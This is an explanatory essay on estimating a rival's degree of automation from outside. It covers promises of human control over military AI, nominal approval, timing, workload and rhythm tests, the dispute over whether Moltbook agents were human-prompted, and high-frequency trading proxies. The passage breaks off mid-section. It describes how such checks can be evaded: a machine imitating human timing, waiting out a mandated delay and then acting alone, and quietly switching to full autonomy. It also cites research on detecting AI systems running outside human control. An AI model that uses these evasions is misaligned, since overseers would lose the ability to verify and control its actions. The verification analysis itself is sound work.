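# Inferring a Rival's Degree of Automation from Externally Observable Behavior

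## What outside observation is meant to reveal

Inferring a rival's degree of automation means estimating, without the rival's cooperation, how many of its decisions machines make and how much human judgment goes into the rest. The rival may be a trading firm, an army or an AI laboratory. The observer may be a competitor, another state or a regulator. The observer works from external behavior: how quickly the rival responds to events, how its actions are spaced in time, how many decisions it issues and what patterns they follow.

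The question becomes pressing when two rivals have promised each other to keep people involved. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reportedly made such a promise about military decisions in November 2026, though no written statement after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Even if both sides want the promise to hold, each gains by automating in secret, because machines are faster. For armed drones, communication delay takes seconds and human thought perhaps minutes, while a machine can react in a fraction of a second (Altmann 2024, *Verification Is Possible*). Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warned that converting some weapons from partial to full autonomy could take no more than a software switch.

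Inspecting a rival's software would not establish how automated its systems are, since the rival could upload a different version soon after the inspectors leave. The rival also has honest reasons to refuse inspection. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, describe a trade-off between transparency and security, in which access that proves compliance may also show the other side where to strike. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it expected the United States to exploit them, not because it had weapons to hide. AI laboratories face a similar trade-off. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that a monitor checking the size of a training run could learn how a laboratory organizes its most valuable industrial process.

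States have usually handled this by limiting only what they could watch without help. Coe and Vaynman find that most Cold War agreements covered arms that each superpower could monitor unilaterally. They also give a condition for a deal without inspections to hold:

$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau_c(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda\,(W - V) - k$$

The left side is what a cheater stands to lose. $S$ is the surplus that the deal creates, $\lambda$ is the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds, and $\tau_c$ is the chance that the other side's own intelligence catches the attempt. The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the value of conflict once armed ($W$) minus the value of being caught and punished ($V$), minus the cost of arming ($k$). The factor $\delta$ discounts the future. A higher $\tau_c$ makes more deals possible.

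Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that successful arming becomes common knowledge at once, which is why $\lambda$ counts as a risk to the cheater. This assumption fits automation badly, because a firm or army that has quietly switched to automatic decisions may go unnoticed for years. Deterrence then depends almost entirely on $\tau_c$, which without inspections can be no better than the observer's methods.

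### Share and depth

Outside observation is meant to estimate two quantities that a rival's behavior might reveal: the share of decisions made without a person's judgment, and the depth of human review over the rest. Engineers have graded automation for decades, but with scales meant for people who can look inside the system. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles, which *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) later refined. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades AI agents (systems built on a language model that take actions in sequence) by the role left to the user, from operator at the bottom to observer at the top.

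Suppose a desk issues 1,000 decisions a day. Machines issue 700 of them without human judgment, and three reviewers handle the other 300, so the automated share is 70 percent. If each reviewer works seven hours, together they have 1,260 minutes for those 300 decisions, or a little over four minutes each.

Now suppose the managers announce that a person will approve everything, and assign one clerk to click through all 1,000 decisions at two seconds each. The nominal automated share falls to zero, but total human attention also falls, from 21 hours a day to about 33 minutes. Anyone who wanted the promise for the sake of human judgment would be better off with the first arrangement.

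Nominal approval occurs when a person formally approves a machine's decision without examining it. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) argue that this is not control because a person who presses a "fire" button on a computer's cue, without clarity or awareness, contributes nothing meaningful to the decision. The policy group ARI describes a hypothetical naval officer who has time to read a 94 percent confidence score but not to ask what the other six percent contains. She authorizes the strike, and the system logs her approval.

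Official definitions can leave the human operator's role unclear. A US Defense Department directive requires a human operator to "select" targets, but Gubrud and Altmann could not tell from its wording whether the operator must pick out a target on the screen or may simply say "Go" when the machine presents only one.

Depth can also shrink without anyone ordering it. For *Signals in the Noise* (2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners about detecting AI systems that operate outside human control. The practitioners repeatedly observed that operators review an agent's output less critically as it proves useful, and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give. The infrastructure traces catalogued in the study do not show this change in the operators, because the machine behaves as it did before.

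Knowing how capable a rival's AI is also doesn't tell an observer how the rival uses it. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a very capable agent that must consult its user before each action has less autonomy than a simple one that can run unattended all day.

### In, on and out of the loop

A common shorthand, which *Command Responsibility* (2021) applies to weapons, classifies automation by where the person is relative to the decision loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each of the desk's 1,000 decisions before it is issued. With a human on the loop, the machine issues all 1,000 while a supervisor watches and can veto any. With the human out of the loop, no person takes part. A single desk can use all three arrangements at once, holding large decisions for approval and releasing small ones with or without supervision.

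Supervised systems are hard to classify. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), holds that an effective veto requires continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene and a mechanism for doing so. Even then, supervisors tend to trust the machine too much (automation bias). Air-defense systems under human supervision have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate the systems.

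Time is the first limit on human supervision. If the desk's decisions are spread evenly over seven hours, they arrive about 25 seconds apart, and an alert supervisor might catch a bad one. If 200 of them arrive within a minute, the supervisor has 0.3 seconds for each. For that minute the desk is in practice running without human oversight, even though its software and staffing haven't changed.

### Five promises and their traces

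The wording of a promise strongly affects whether an observer can check it. The table lists five commitments the desk might make and what a breach of each would look like from outside.

| Commitment | Outward trace of a breach | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each decision | Responses too fast for anyone to have read the case; more decisions than the staff could review | Nominal approval; a machine that waits before acting |
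| A person can veto any decision | Almost none; at most, actions that follow their trigger too quickly for a veto | Whether anyone is watching, and whether a veto would work |
| A minimum delay before acting | Any response that comes sooner than the agreed minimum | Whether anyone uses the delay to think |
| A limit on decisions per operator | A daily total above the limit multiplied by the number of operators | The number of operators, unless the observer learns it elsewhere |
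| A cap on the automated share | None in any single decision; a shift in the statistical mix of many | Which decisions machines made |

The minimum delay is the easiest to observe from outside, because the agreement sets the threshold and the observer doesn't need to estimate how fast people think. Gubrud and Altmann proposed a similar rule for defensive weapons exempt from a ban, under which the system should, where human reaction is possible, hold fire to allow a human decision until safety compels an automatic response. The ICRC has raised a similar idea, a guaranteed alert with enough time for a person to authorize or intervene. The weakness is that if the desk promises to wait 60 seconds, a machine can comply by waiting 60 seconds and then acting alone.

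To check a limit on decisions per operator, an observer must learn the number of operators from another source. If the limit is 100 decisions per day, the desk's 1,000 daily decisions require ten operators, so an observer who knows from hiring records that the desk employs three has found a breach. Altmann suggests a military version of this test. If a swarm splits into more independent groups than any plausible number of operators could direct, that would justify a demand for records.

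The cap on the automated share is harder to check, though staffing can help there too. Suppose the cap is 70 percent and the rival makes 1,000 decisions a day, so people must make at least 300 of them. If the staff could review no more than 200 in a day, machines must be making at least 800, which exceeds the cap. When staffing gives no such bound, the observer has to estimate the share statistically and accept some error.

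If a rival promises that a person approves each decision, outside observation will catch a violation only if the rival is careless. Bollinger and colleagues rate continuous or inhumanly fast activity as a low-value trace, since a capable system can imitate human timing. That rating rests on the judgment of three experts and concerns runaway AI systems, which may hide their activity differently than a firm or an army would. The reasoning still applies to these rivals. A very fast response is evidence of automation, but a slow one is only weak evidence that a person was involved.

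The right to veto leaves the least to observe, because a supervisor who never objects looks the same from outside as no supervisor at all. If an agreement relies on the veto alone, an outside observer has almost nothing to check.

### What a delay measures

Several of these traces depend on response latency, the time between an event the rival could react to and the rival's reaction. An observer seldom sees the rival's thinking time directly. The visible interval is a sum:

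*observed interval = time for the news to reach the rival + time to decide + time for the action to travel and become visible*

The timing of a price change does not by itself show how long the desk took to decide on it. Suppose the desk changes a price 2.0 seconds after a public announcement, and the network takes 0.1 seconds in each direction. If the desk received the news when it was published, it had 1.8 seconds to decide, hardly enough for a person to read the announcement and weigh it. If it pays for a service that delivered the news 40 seconds early, it had nearly 42 seconds, and a person could well have made the change. If its software checks the source only at intervals and picked up the news 1.7 seconds late, the decision took 0.1 seconds.

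If the rival learned of an event earlier than the observer assumes, its people seem to react as fast as machines, which leads to false accusations. If it learned later, its machines look slower than they are, which hides automation. Unknown network delay also hides automation. For example, a drone's satellite link can add seconds to a reaction that took the computer almost no time. An observer who subtracts too much for network delay may mistake people for machines.

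The most helpful evidence is proof of the earliest time the news could have reached the rival. The interval between that time and the rival's response is an upper limit on the decision time, regardless of network delays. A limit of half a second is informative, while one of ten minutes is compatible with almost any degree of automation.

Advance authorization is a deeper difficulty because better clocks do not remove it. For example, a trader might approve an instruction at 9:00 a.m. to sell 100 shares if the price falls below 95. The price falls below 95 at 2:07 p.m., and the order goes out 40 milliseconds later. That delay measures how quickly the machine carried out a decision the trader had made five hours earlier.

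Whether that counts as a human decision depends on how much the person settled in advance. The ICRC distinguishes weapons whose user chooses the specific target, time and place at launch from weapons that a person activates and the environment later triggers. Users of the second kind do not know what the weapon will hit or when, and a landmine is the extreme case. The trader's order falls between the two, since it fixes the asset, price and quantity but the market determines when it executes. An instruction to sell whatever looks overpriced would be much closer to the mine, though its timestamps could look identical to those of the trader's order. An agreement therefore has to state how specific and recent an authorization must be, or the two sides will interpret the same fast response differently.

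Adaptation to unexpected events, rather than speed, may help to separate the cases. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, observes that hundreds of drones moving together suggest machine control, since people could hardly coordinate so many, but that drones following pre-programmed GPS routes could look similar. He therefore considers whether the drones change their behavior when outside events intervene, which drones on a fixed route cannot do. The test weakens as the rival prepares for more contingencies, because a long enough list of standing instructions will cover most surprises.

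### Misses, false alarms and the weight of evidence

Any rule, such as flagging a desk that ever responds within a second, will misclassify some parties. The detection rate is the share of violators that the rule flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of compliant parties that it flags. Nuclear negotiators faced both kinds of error in 1963. Daley recounts that seismology could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so a listening station could miss a test or report an earthquake as one. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

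In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that arms may go undetected, but one that does not arm never triggers the signal. Evidence from behavior does produce false alarms, because standing instructions and early news both make compliant desks look automated.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a finding favors one explanation over another. It is the probability of the finding if the rival is in breach, divided by its probability if the rival complies. Suppose, with invented figures, that a desk in breach responds within a second on 60 days out of 100, and a compliant desk does so on 5 out of 100 because of its standing instructions. A day with such a response has a likelihood ratio of 60/5, or 12. A day without one has a ratio of 40/95, about 0.42, which is mild evidence of compliance. If a single standing instruction caused fast responses on five days in a row, the five ratios cannot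 be multiplied together.

The odds of a breach depend on both the ratio and the base rate, which is the share of such desks that are in breach. A ratio of 12 means odds of twelve to one only if half of those desks are in breach to begin with.

Estimating the 60 and the 5 requires checking the method against ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of which actions were automated, and this is scarce. One cybersecurity practitioner told Bollinger and colleagues that network defenders do not record whether an attack involved AI, because knowing makes no difference to stopping it. Without such records, an observer can still establish that a desk responds faster than it did last year, or faster than its competitors, but cannot estimate the error rate of attributing that speed to automation.

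## Reading timestamps: speed, workload and rhythm

The time of an action is often public even when everything else about it is private. Price changes, posts and orders all carry timestamps. An observer who collects enough of them can look for responses that came too fast for a person, totals too large for the known staff, and rhythms that people are unlikely to produce. The main question in a 2026 dispute over Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, was how to interpret such rhythms.

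### Speed

People press a key about 0.2 seconds after a light comes on, and slightly sooner after a sound. They need longer when they have to choose. In experiments that Julius Merkel published in 1885, people who knew which signal was coming responded in 0.19 seconds on average. People who faced ten possible signals, each with its own key, took 0.62 seconds. William Hick, in *On the Rate of Gain of Information* (1952), described the pattern with what is now called Hick's law:

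$$T = a + b\log_2(n+1)$$

Here $T$ is the response time, $n$ is the number of equally likely signals, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the task. Merkel's two figures give an $a$ of about 0.01 seconds and a $b$ of about 0.18. For four signals the formula then predicts 0.42 seconds, and Merkel measured 0.43.

Hick's law covers practised responses in which the right answer is never in doubt. A person who has to read something first needs far longer. At an ordinary 240 words a minute, a 30-word announcement takes seven and a half seconds to read, before any thought about what to do. An observer can therefore use either reaction time or reading time as the minimum time for a human response. Using reaction time, a fraction of a second, will rarely misclassify a person as a machine, but it detects only machines that haven't been deliberately slowed. Using reading time detects more machines,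 but it assumes that the person started reading when the news came out.

A subtler check is to compare delays with difficulty, because people take longer over harder choices. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed Strength of Preference*, showed that people decide most slowly when two options appeal to them almost equally, so their delays reveal how strongly they prefer one. An observer could sort a rival's decisions from clear-cut to borderline and see whether the delays grow. A program that applies a fixed rule takes about the same time over every case, so constant delays suggest automation. Growing delays are much weaker evidence of people, since language models that reason before they answer also spend longer on hard problems.

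Sprinting has enforced a minimum reaction time for decades. Sensors in the starting blocks record when each athlete begins to push, and officials count any start within 0.1 seconds of the gun as false, on the theory that nobody can hear the gun and react that quickly. Linford Christie, the defending champion, was disqualified from the 1996 Olympic 100-metre final after two false starts, the second timed at 0.086 seconds. At the 2022 world championships, officials disqualified Devon Allen from the 110-metre hurdles final for a start of 0.099 seconds, although his start of 0.101 seconds in the semifinal had been legal.

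Allen insisted he had waited for the gun, and he may have been right. In *Sprint Starts and the Minimum Auditory Reaction Time*, Pain and Hibbs (2007) tested nine athletes, and five of them averaged reaction times under 0.1 seconds in at least one condition. Reaction times at the 2022 championships were also unusually fast across the field, which led some analysts to suspect the timing equipment. The rule also fails to catch an athlete who guesses when the gun will fire and leaves 0.12 seconds after it, even though he hasn't reacted to the gun.

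A rival may respond to thousands of events, so an observer can count how often it responds faster than the minimum human reaction time, taken here as 0.1 seconds. This is safer than relying on the rival's single fastest response, because some very fast "responses" will be coincidences, actions already under way when the event occurred. If a desk acts at random about once every ten seconds, an action will fall within 0.1 seconds after any given event about 1 percent of the time, or roughly 100 times over 10,000 events. If the observer counts 3,000 such responses, neither coincidence nor an occasional clock error will explain that many.

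### Workload

Review takes time, so any staff has a workload ceiling, the largest number of decisions it could review in a given time. Turned around, the same arithmetic gives the number of reviewers a rival needs:

$$\text{reviewers needed} = \frac{\text{decisions per day} \times \text{review time}}{\text{hours per reviewer}}$$

If a firm issues 600 decisions a day and a proper review of each takes 10 minutes, reviewing them all takes 100 person-hours a day. That requires 13 people working eight-hour shifts, or 16 if breaks and meetings leave only six and a half hours of each shift for reviewing.

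Suppose hiring records show that the firm has five reviewers. Together they have 40 hours a day, enough to review 240 decisions at ten minutes each. Either the other 360 decisions went out without review, or people reviewed all 600 at an average of four minutes each. The observer cannot tell which from the count alone, because it limits only the combination of how many decisions people reviewed and how long they spent on each.

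Review time is the least reliable input. If four minutes is enough to review a decision, the five reviewers are doing their job. A careful observer therefore uses the shortest time in which anyone could do the work and flags only totals that the staff couldn't reach even at that speed. Measuring over shorter windows makes the test stricter. If 120 of the 600 decisions go out within an hour of some news, and each responds to it, the firm would need 20 people reviewing during that hour at ten minutes per decision, whatever its daily average.

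*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm flagged claims in which the treatment did not match the diagnosis, and doctors signed the denials in batches. Cigna disputed the account. The 1.2-second figure came from internal company records, which an outside observer would not normally have.

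The workload formula probably would not have exposed the practice without those records. At one minute each, 300,000 denials take 5,000 hours, which is about two months of full-time work for 15 doctors. A large insurer could plausibly employ that many doctors. An outsider would also have had trouble getting the total, because each patient saw only their own denial.

An outside observer can use the formula when the volume is extreme. Moltbook is a Reddit-style forum that opened in January 2026 for AI agents only, and people were meant to watch. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) counted 118,199 comments from four accounts on February 5. Four people typing around the clock would each have had 2.9 seconds per comment. Li suspected a single operator, who would have had 0.7 seconds. Machines must have produced nearly all of those comments, although a person presumably decided to start the posting.

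### Clock times and daily cycles

People sleep, and most of them take weekends off. An observer can sort a rival's actions by hour of the day and measure how evenly they spread with entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of actions that fall in hour $i$. If everything happens in one hour, $H$ is 0 bits. Activity spread evenly over an eight-hour working day gives 3 bits, and over all 24 hours it gives the maximum, about 4.58.

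*Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to the 20 most active accounts on Moltbook. Entropy ranged from 0.89 bits, roughly what activity concentrated in two hours would produce, to 4.56 bits, which indicates almost even activity around the clock. Across the platform, 54.8 percent of posts fell within six peak hours, compared with the 25 percent expected from an even spread.

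A person working alone could not keep up the near-level pattern for long, but a team on shifts could. The concentrated patterns don't prove that people are doing the work either. An agent that runs on someone's laptop stops when the laptop is shut down, so its activity follows its owner's daily schedule even if the owner makes none of its decisions. A firm's business can also create cycles. For example, a program that trades shares is idle on Sunday because the market is closed.

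A finer test uses the minute and second of each action. People pay little attention to the exact second at which they act, so their timestamps should be spread about evenly across the seconds of the minute and, over enough days, the minutes of the hour. Programs on a timer tend to act at particular seconds or minutes. *Detecting and Analyzing Automated Activity on Twitter* (Zhang and Paxson, 2011) used a chi-squared test based on this difference and found a high degree of automation in 16 percent of active accounts. Among accounts that seemed to post only through a web browser, 11 percent were automated and had disguised where their posts came from.

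The test works as follows. Take 240 posts and sort them by minute of the hour into 12 five-minute bins. An indifferent poster should put about 20 in each. Suppose the first bin holds 75 and each of the other eleven holds 15. For every bin, square the difference between the actual and expected count, divide by the expected count, and add up the results:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(75-20)^2}{20} + 11\times\frac{(15-20)^2}{20} = 165$$

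An account that posts without regard to the clock would produce a value above about 31 only once in a thousand tries. Zhang and Paxson also looked for timestamps that were spread too evenly. Exactly 20 posts in every bin would give a value of zero, while chance typically produces around 11. A value that low would suggest a program that spaces its posts deliberately.

The minute of the hour needs more careful interpretation for a firm or an army than it did on Twitter. Meetings start on the hour, markets open at fixed times and officials publish figures at 8:30, so the actions of people responding to these events also cluster at round times. The second of the minute is less affected, at least when the observer excludes responses to scheduled events.

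### The coefficient of variation

Some automated systems act at steady intervals unrelated to round clock times. The coefficient of variation detects this regularity by dividing the standard deviation of the intervals between actions by their mean.

Five intervals of 3.8, 4.1, 4.0, 3.9 and 4.2 hours between actions have a mean of 4 hours and a standard deviation of 0.14 hours, so their coefficient of variation is 0.035. Four intervals of six minutes followed by one of 19.6 hours also have a mean of 4 hours, but their standard deviation is 7.8 hours and their coefficient is 1.95. Both series contain the same number of actions over 20 hours, but the first looks like a timer and the second like a burst of work followed by a long break.

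Between these lies purely random timing, in which an action is equally likely at every moment regardless of when the last one occurred (a Poisson process). If actions come at an average rate $\lambda$, the chance of waiting longer than $t$ for the next one is $e^{-\lambda t}$. The mean wait is $1/\lambda$ and the mean squared wait is $2/\lambda^2$. The variance is the mean square minus the square of the mean:

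$$\frac{2}{\lambda^2} - \frac{1}{\lambda^2} = \frac{1}{\lambda^2}$$

The standard deviation is therefore $1/\lambda$, the same as the mean, so the coefficient of variation is 1 at any rate of activity. Values well below 1 indicate that something is spacing the actions out, while values well above 1 indicate bunching, which could come from a person's working habits or a program that handles work in batches.

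### The Moltbook dispute

Most Moltbook accounts ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that activates an AI agent on a timer called a heartbeat. Li reasoned that an agent left to run on its own would post at steady intervals, and that a person prompting it on a whim would make those intervals irregular. This reverses the usual approach to bot detection, because every account was nominally a machine and Li was looking for the ones directed by people.

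Li computed the coefficient for the 9,838 authors who had posted at least five times, leaving out comments because agents often write them in reaction to other posts. Li classified the 15.3 percent of authors below 0.5 as autonomous, the 54.8 percent above 1.0 as human-influenced, and the remaining 29.9 percent as ambiguous. Based on these labels and other evidence, Li argued that people were behind most of the posts that had made headlines, including claims of machine consciousness and a new religion.

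Two months later, in *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) examined the 100 most active accounts still running at the end of a 40-day period. They classed 99 as irregular (a coefficient of 0.7 or more) and took this as a sign of automation. The busiest account had performed 58,995 actions with a median interval of 0.012 seconds, and 26.1 percent of intervals across all 100 accounts were shorter than one second.

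The two results do not directly contradict each other. Zerhoudi and colleagues chose accounts for their volume and counted comments as well as posts, so their 99 accounts might have been labeled differently under Li's rules. Their figures still show that irregular timing does not, in general, imply a human operator. Li also discarded every interval under one second to remove duplicate submissions, which removed the clearest evidence of automation in the record.

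In *Autoreflection*, Lewis (2026) replied to Li that an agent can look irregular for ordinary reasons even when nobody is prompting it. It may respond at once when other users mention it, or retry later after the platform limits its requests. Its laptop may shut down, or its owner may run out of paid computing credit. Agents can also wake up and decide not to post. Lewis concludes that regular timing can settle whether an agent is running unprompted, while irregular timing is only evidence.

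Deciding not to post can put even a perfectly punctual agent in Li's ambiguous range. Suppose an agent wakes exactly every four hours and posts with probability $p$ each time, independently of what it did before. The number of wake-ups between posts then has a mean of $1/p$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-p}/p$, so the coefficient of variation is $\sqrt{1-p}$. This is 0.71 for an agent that posts at half its wake-ups and 0.95 for one that posts at a tenth of them. An agent would have to post at more than three-quarters of its wake-ups for the coefficient to fall below 0.5.

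An agent that reacts to its feed could score even higher. Zerhoudi and colleagues point out that if many independent accounts produce the posts in a feed, and an agent decides separately whether to answer each one, its replies should be randomly timed, with a coefficient of 1. Li's human-influenced category begins at that value. They tested this prediction on 545,833 intervals from their 100 accounts and rejected it decisively. However, they pooled the accounts before testing, and a mixture of fast and slow random posters also fails that test because it contains too many short and too many long waits. The sub-second bursts are therefore better evidence of scripts than the failed test is.

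Low values are also unreliable, because five posts leave only four intervals. If an author posts purely at random, the chance that four intervals give a coefficient below 0.5 is 13 or 20 percent, depending on whether the standard deviation divides by three or by four. Random posters with five posts each would therefore yield about as many "autonomous" authors as Li found. Longer records would reduce these errors, and the paper offers some evidence that record length matters. When Li extended the observation period from ten days to fourteen, some authors who had looked regular no longer did, which lowered the autonomous share by 4.7 percentage points.

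The assumed heartbeat interval is also in doubt. Li took it to be at least four hours, which allows at most six wake-ups a day, but reported that autonomous agents posted a median of 11.3 times a day. Many of them must have followed a different schedule. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe a default of 30 minutes and found six changes to Moltbook's instructions during their study, so the two intervals may have applied at different times. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* that owners could set the interval.

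Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, looked for the four-hour cycle across the whole platform by placing every action on a four-hour clock face and averaging the positions. The result, $r$, is 0 if the actions are spread evenly and 1 if they all fall at the same point. Eziz obtained 0.0308, and a search for repeating frequencies showed no dominant four-hour cycle. With so many actions, even that tiny value was statistically distinguishable from zero, so an observer should look at the size of a pattern as well as its significance. Individual accounts may still have heartbeats, since the cycles of thousands of agents that started at different moments would cancel each other out.

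Sub-second gaps between comments are stronger evidence of automation than any coefficient. Lewis studied an account called eudaemon_0 that posted two comments of 704 and 763 characters less than a thousandth of a second apart. Nearly half of the intervals between its 6,224 comments were under five seconds. No one types that fast, so software must have submitted the comments. But timestamps record only when text was submitted, and a person could have ordered or even written a batch of comments beforehand. The timestamps therefore do not quite establish Lewis's claim that such signatures rule out human puppeteering. Still, the account averaged about one comment every two and a half minutes over eleven days, so it is unlikely that anyone wrote them all by hand.

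### What the outage can and cannot validate

Li acknowledged having no independent record of which posts people had prompted. Li had expected promotional language and the owners' Twitter profiles to reflect human influence, but neither was significantly associated with the timing labels. The main support for those labels came from the aftermath of a security breach that forced Moltbook offline, reportedly for 44 hours. The restart reset every agent's login credentials. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. Li took this to show that human-operated accounts had returned first.

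The 36.9 percent figure conflicts with the same paper's main result, in which 54.8 percent of authors score above 1.0. Li doesn't explain the lower figure. It may be left over from an earlier version that covered ten days, but that is a guess. With 54.8 percent as the baseline, irregular authors are still over-represented among early returners, but by a factor of 1.6 instead of 2.4.

The outage may have produced much of what remains. Suppose an agent posts every four hours except during the outage, so that its record contains ten four-hour intervals and one 48-hour gap. The mean interval is then 8 hours and the standard deviation is 12.6, so the coefficient of variation rises from 0 to 1.58, and Li's rule would label the agent human-influenced. Li describes no correction for the outage. Authors who returned quickly are likely to have such a gap in their records, while the overall figure includes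 many who posted only before the outage or only after it. This artifact would therefore produce a higher share of irregular authors among the early returners even if no person had prompted any of them.

Li also gives two conflicting descriptions of who returned first after the outage. Li says in one passage that human-operated accounts did, because someone had to log the agents back in. In another, Li attributes the autonomous share's rise to 47.9 percent after the restart to heartbeat-driven agents, which needed no reconfiguration and resumed before people did. If either order of return counts as support, the outage cannot test the labels. And since every agent needed new credentials, an early return mainly shows that the owner was paying attention, and an attentive owner may still run a fully automatic agent.

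Even the dates of the outage are uncertain. Li puts the shutdown at 17:35 on January 31 and the restart at 13:25 on February 3, nearly 68 hours later. Elsewhere Li dates the shutdown to February 1, which would fit the stated 44 hours. On either date, the platform would have been down for all of February 2. But Price and colleagues count 7,899 posts that day, Zerhoudi and colleagues show a spike in activity, and Li's own data include 101 comments from the four flooding accounts. Luo and colleagues were also collecting posts from the platform's public interface that day.

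Some interruption probably occurred. Eziz reports a 41.7-hour gap in the archive, and Price and colleagues' data contain no comments from February 1. Until someone establishes when accounts could post, the order in which they returned is weak evidence about who was running them.

### What timestamps can prove

A series of responses faster than any human could react proves that a machine executed them, provided the observer has allowed for coincidences and clock errors. If there are more actions than any possible staff could handle, people did not review every decision. Posting on the exact minute, day and night for weeks, proves that a scheduler released the posts. None of these findings rules out that a person authorized the actions in advance, for example by writing and scheduling ten posts that morning.

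Low coefficients from short records, nearly constant activity around the clock, and delays that don't grow with task difficulty only suggest automation. An observer can combine these signs, but two measures taken from the same timestamps are rarely independent evidence.

Timing can't prove human judgment, because a machine can be as slow and uneven as a person. Even when a person does intervene, they may not be making any judgment about the decisions at issue. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers ran their own agents on Moltbook on a 20-minute timer. When a session failed, someone restarted it by hand, sometimes at a faster or slower pace than before. These restarts made the timing irregular, but the agents still wrote every post.

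## Identifying high-frequency traders from market data

Stock exchanges timestamp orders to a thousandth of a second or finer, and economists have long used those records to estimate how much trading is automated. They usually study high-frequency trading, in which a firm trades its own money using algorithms that respond to the market within milliseconds. Their methods are worth studying because some of them, unlike the timing labels on Moltbook, have been tested against independent records of which orders came from algorithms.

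### The order book

Most stocks trade through an order book, an exchange's list of standing offers to buy and sell. A trader adds to the book with a limit order, such as an offer to sell 100 shares at $20.14 or better. The highest price any buyer offers is the bid, the lowest price any seller will accept is the ask, and the number of shares available at those prices is the depth. A trade happens when someone accepts a standing offer. Until then, the trader who posted the offer can cancel it or revise its price or size. Each of these actions generates a message, and exchanges sell the message stream to subscribers.

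Traders cancel most limit orders before they are filled. *Low-latency trading* (Hasbrouck and Saar, 2013) examined 351 Nasdaq stocks in October 2007 and found that the average stock received about 45,500 limit orders a day, of which traders cancelled about 40,900. Cancelling protects traders when prices change. If good news arrives while a trader is offering shares at $20.14, a faster trader will buy them at that price unless the seller withdraws the offer first. Traders with fast machines can risk keeping many offers open because they can withdraw them in time, so frequent cancellation became a common sign of high-frequency trading.

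Public data do not include the sender of a message. This anonymity protects large investors, since others could trade ahead of a pension fund if they recognized its orders. Nasdaq's feed gives each order a reference number that links it to its cancellation or execution, but a replacement order gets a new number. An outsider can see that someone withdrew an offer and someone posted a similar one two milliseconds later, but cannot tell whether the same trader did both.

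Order-book data also omit failed attempts, so when traders race for the same opportunity, the data show only the winner. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used exchange messages that included the failed attempts, and found that these races happened about once a minute in each FTSE 100 stock. They most often lasted five to ten millionths of a second.

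### Eight proxies in ten messages

Without traders' names, researchers rely on proxies, which are quantities they can compute from the public message stream and expect to rise and fall with high-frequency trading. The ten messages below show how the main proxies work. Hasbrouck and Saar printed these messages as part of a longer sequence from October 2, 2007, for ADC Telecommunications shares. Every message concerns an order to sell 100 shares, and the bid stayed at $20.11 throughout.

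| Message | Milliseconds since the first | Action | Price of the order | Ask afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Submit | $20.18 | $20.14 |
| 2 | 30 | Cancel | $20.18 | $20.14 |
| 3 | 32 | Submit | $20.13 | $20.13 |
| 4 | 42 | Cancel | $20.13 | $20.14 |
| 5 | 53 | Submit | $20.16 | $20.14 |
| 6 | 60 | Cancel | $20.16 | $20.14 |
| 7 | 63 | Submit | $20.13 | $20.13 |
| 8 | 72 | Cancel | $20.13 | $20.14 |
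| 9 | 83 | Submit | $20.16 | $20.14 |
| 10 | 86 | Cancel | $20.16 | $20.14 |

*Message traffic* is the total number of messages, which is ten here. There are five *cancellations*. *Monitoring intensity* is the number of cancellations plus revisions, which is also five because this trader revised nothing.

*Fleeting orders* are those that a trader cancels or revises very soon after posting them. All five orders are fleeting under a cutoff of 100 milliseconds, since the longest lasted 30. Hasbrouck and Saar used a cutoff of two seconds when they first studied fleeting orders, in work from 2002, and found that about a quarter of all orders on one electronic market fell within it.

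*Quote intensity* counts changes in the bid, the ask or the depth at those prices. Here the ask changes four times. This proxy takes little computation because it needs only the best prices, not the whole message stream. *Flickering quotes* measures the size of such movements as the standard deviation of the midpoint between bid and ask over 100 milliseconds. Here the midpoint moves between $20.125 and $20.12, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 cents.

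*Speed of response* counts reactions within 100 milliseconds of a better bid or ask. Message 3 improves the ask, and message 5, a new sell order, comes 21 milliseconds later. The same algorithm probably sent both, but message 5 would still count as a response because anonymous data don't distinguish a competitor's reaction from a trader's own next move. Hasbrouck and Saar found that, across the market, responses to better prices peaked after two to three milliseconds, about a hundredth of a human reaction time.

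The eighth proxy, *strategic runs*, treats all ten messages as one continuing action.

### Building a strategic run

A strategic run is a chain of orders that probably came from one algorithm. Messages 1 and 2 share a reference number because they concern the same order. Hasbrouck and Saar had to infer the link between messages 2 and 3. They assumed that a new order replaces a cancelled one if it has the same direction and number of shares and arrives within 100 milliseconds of the cancellation.

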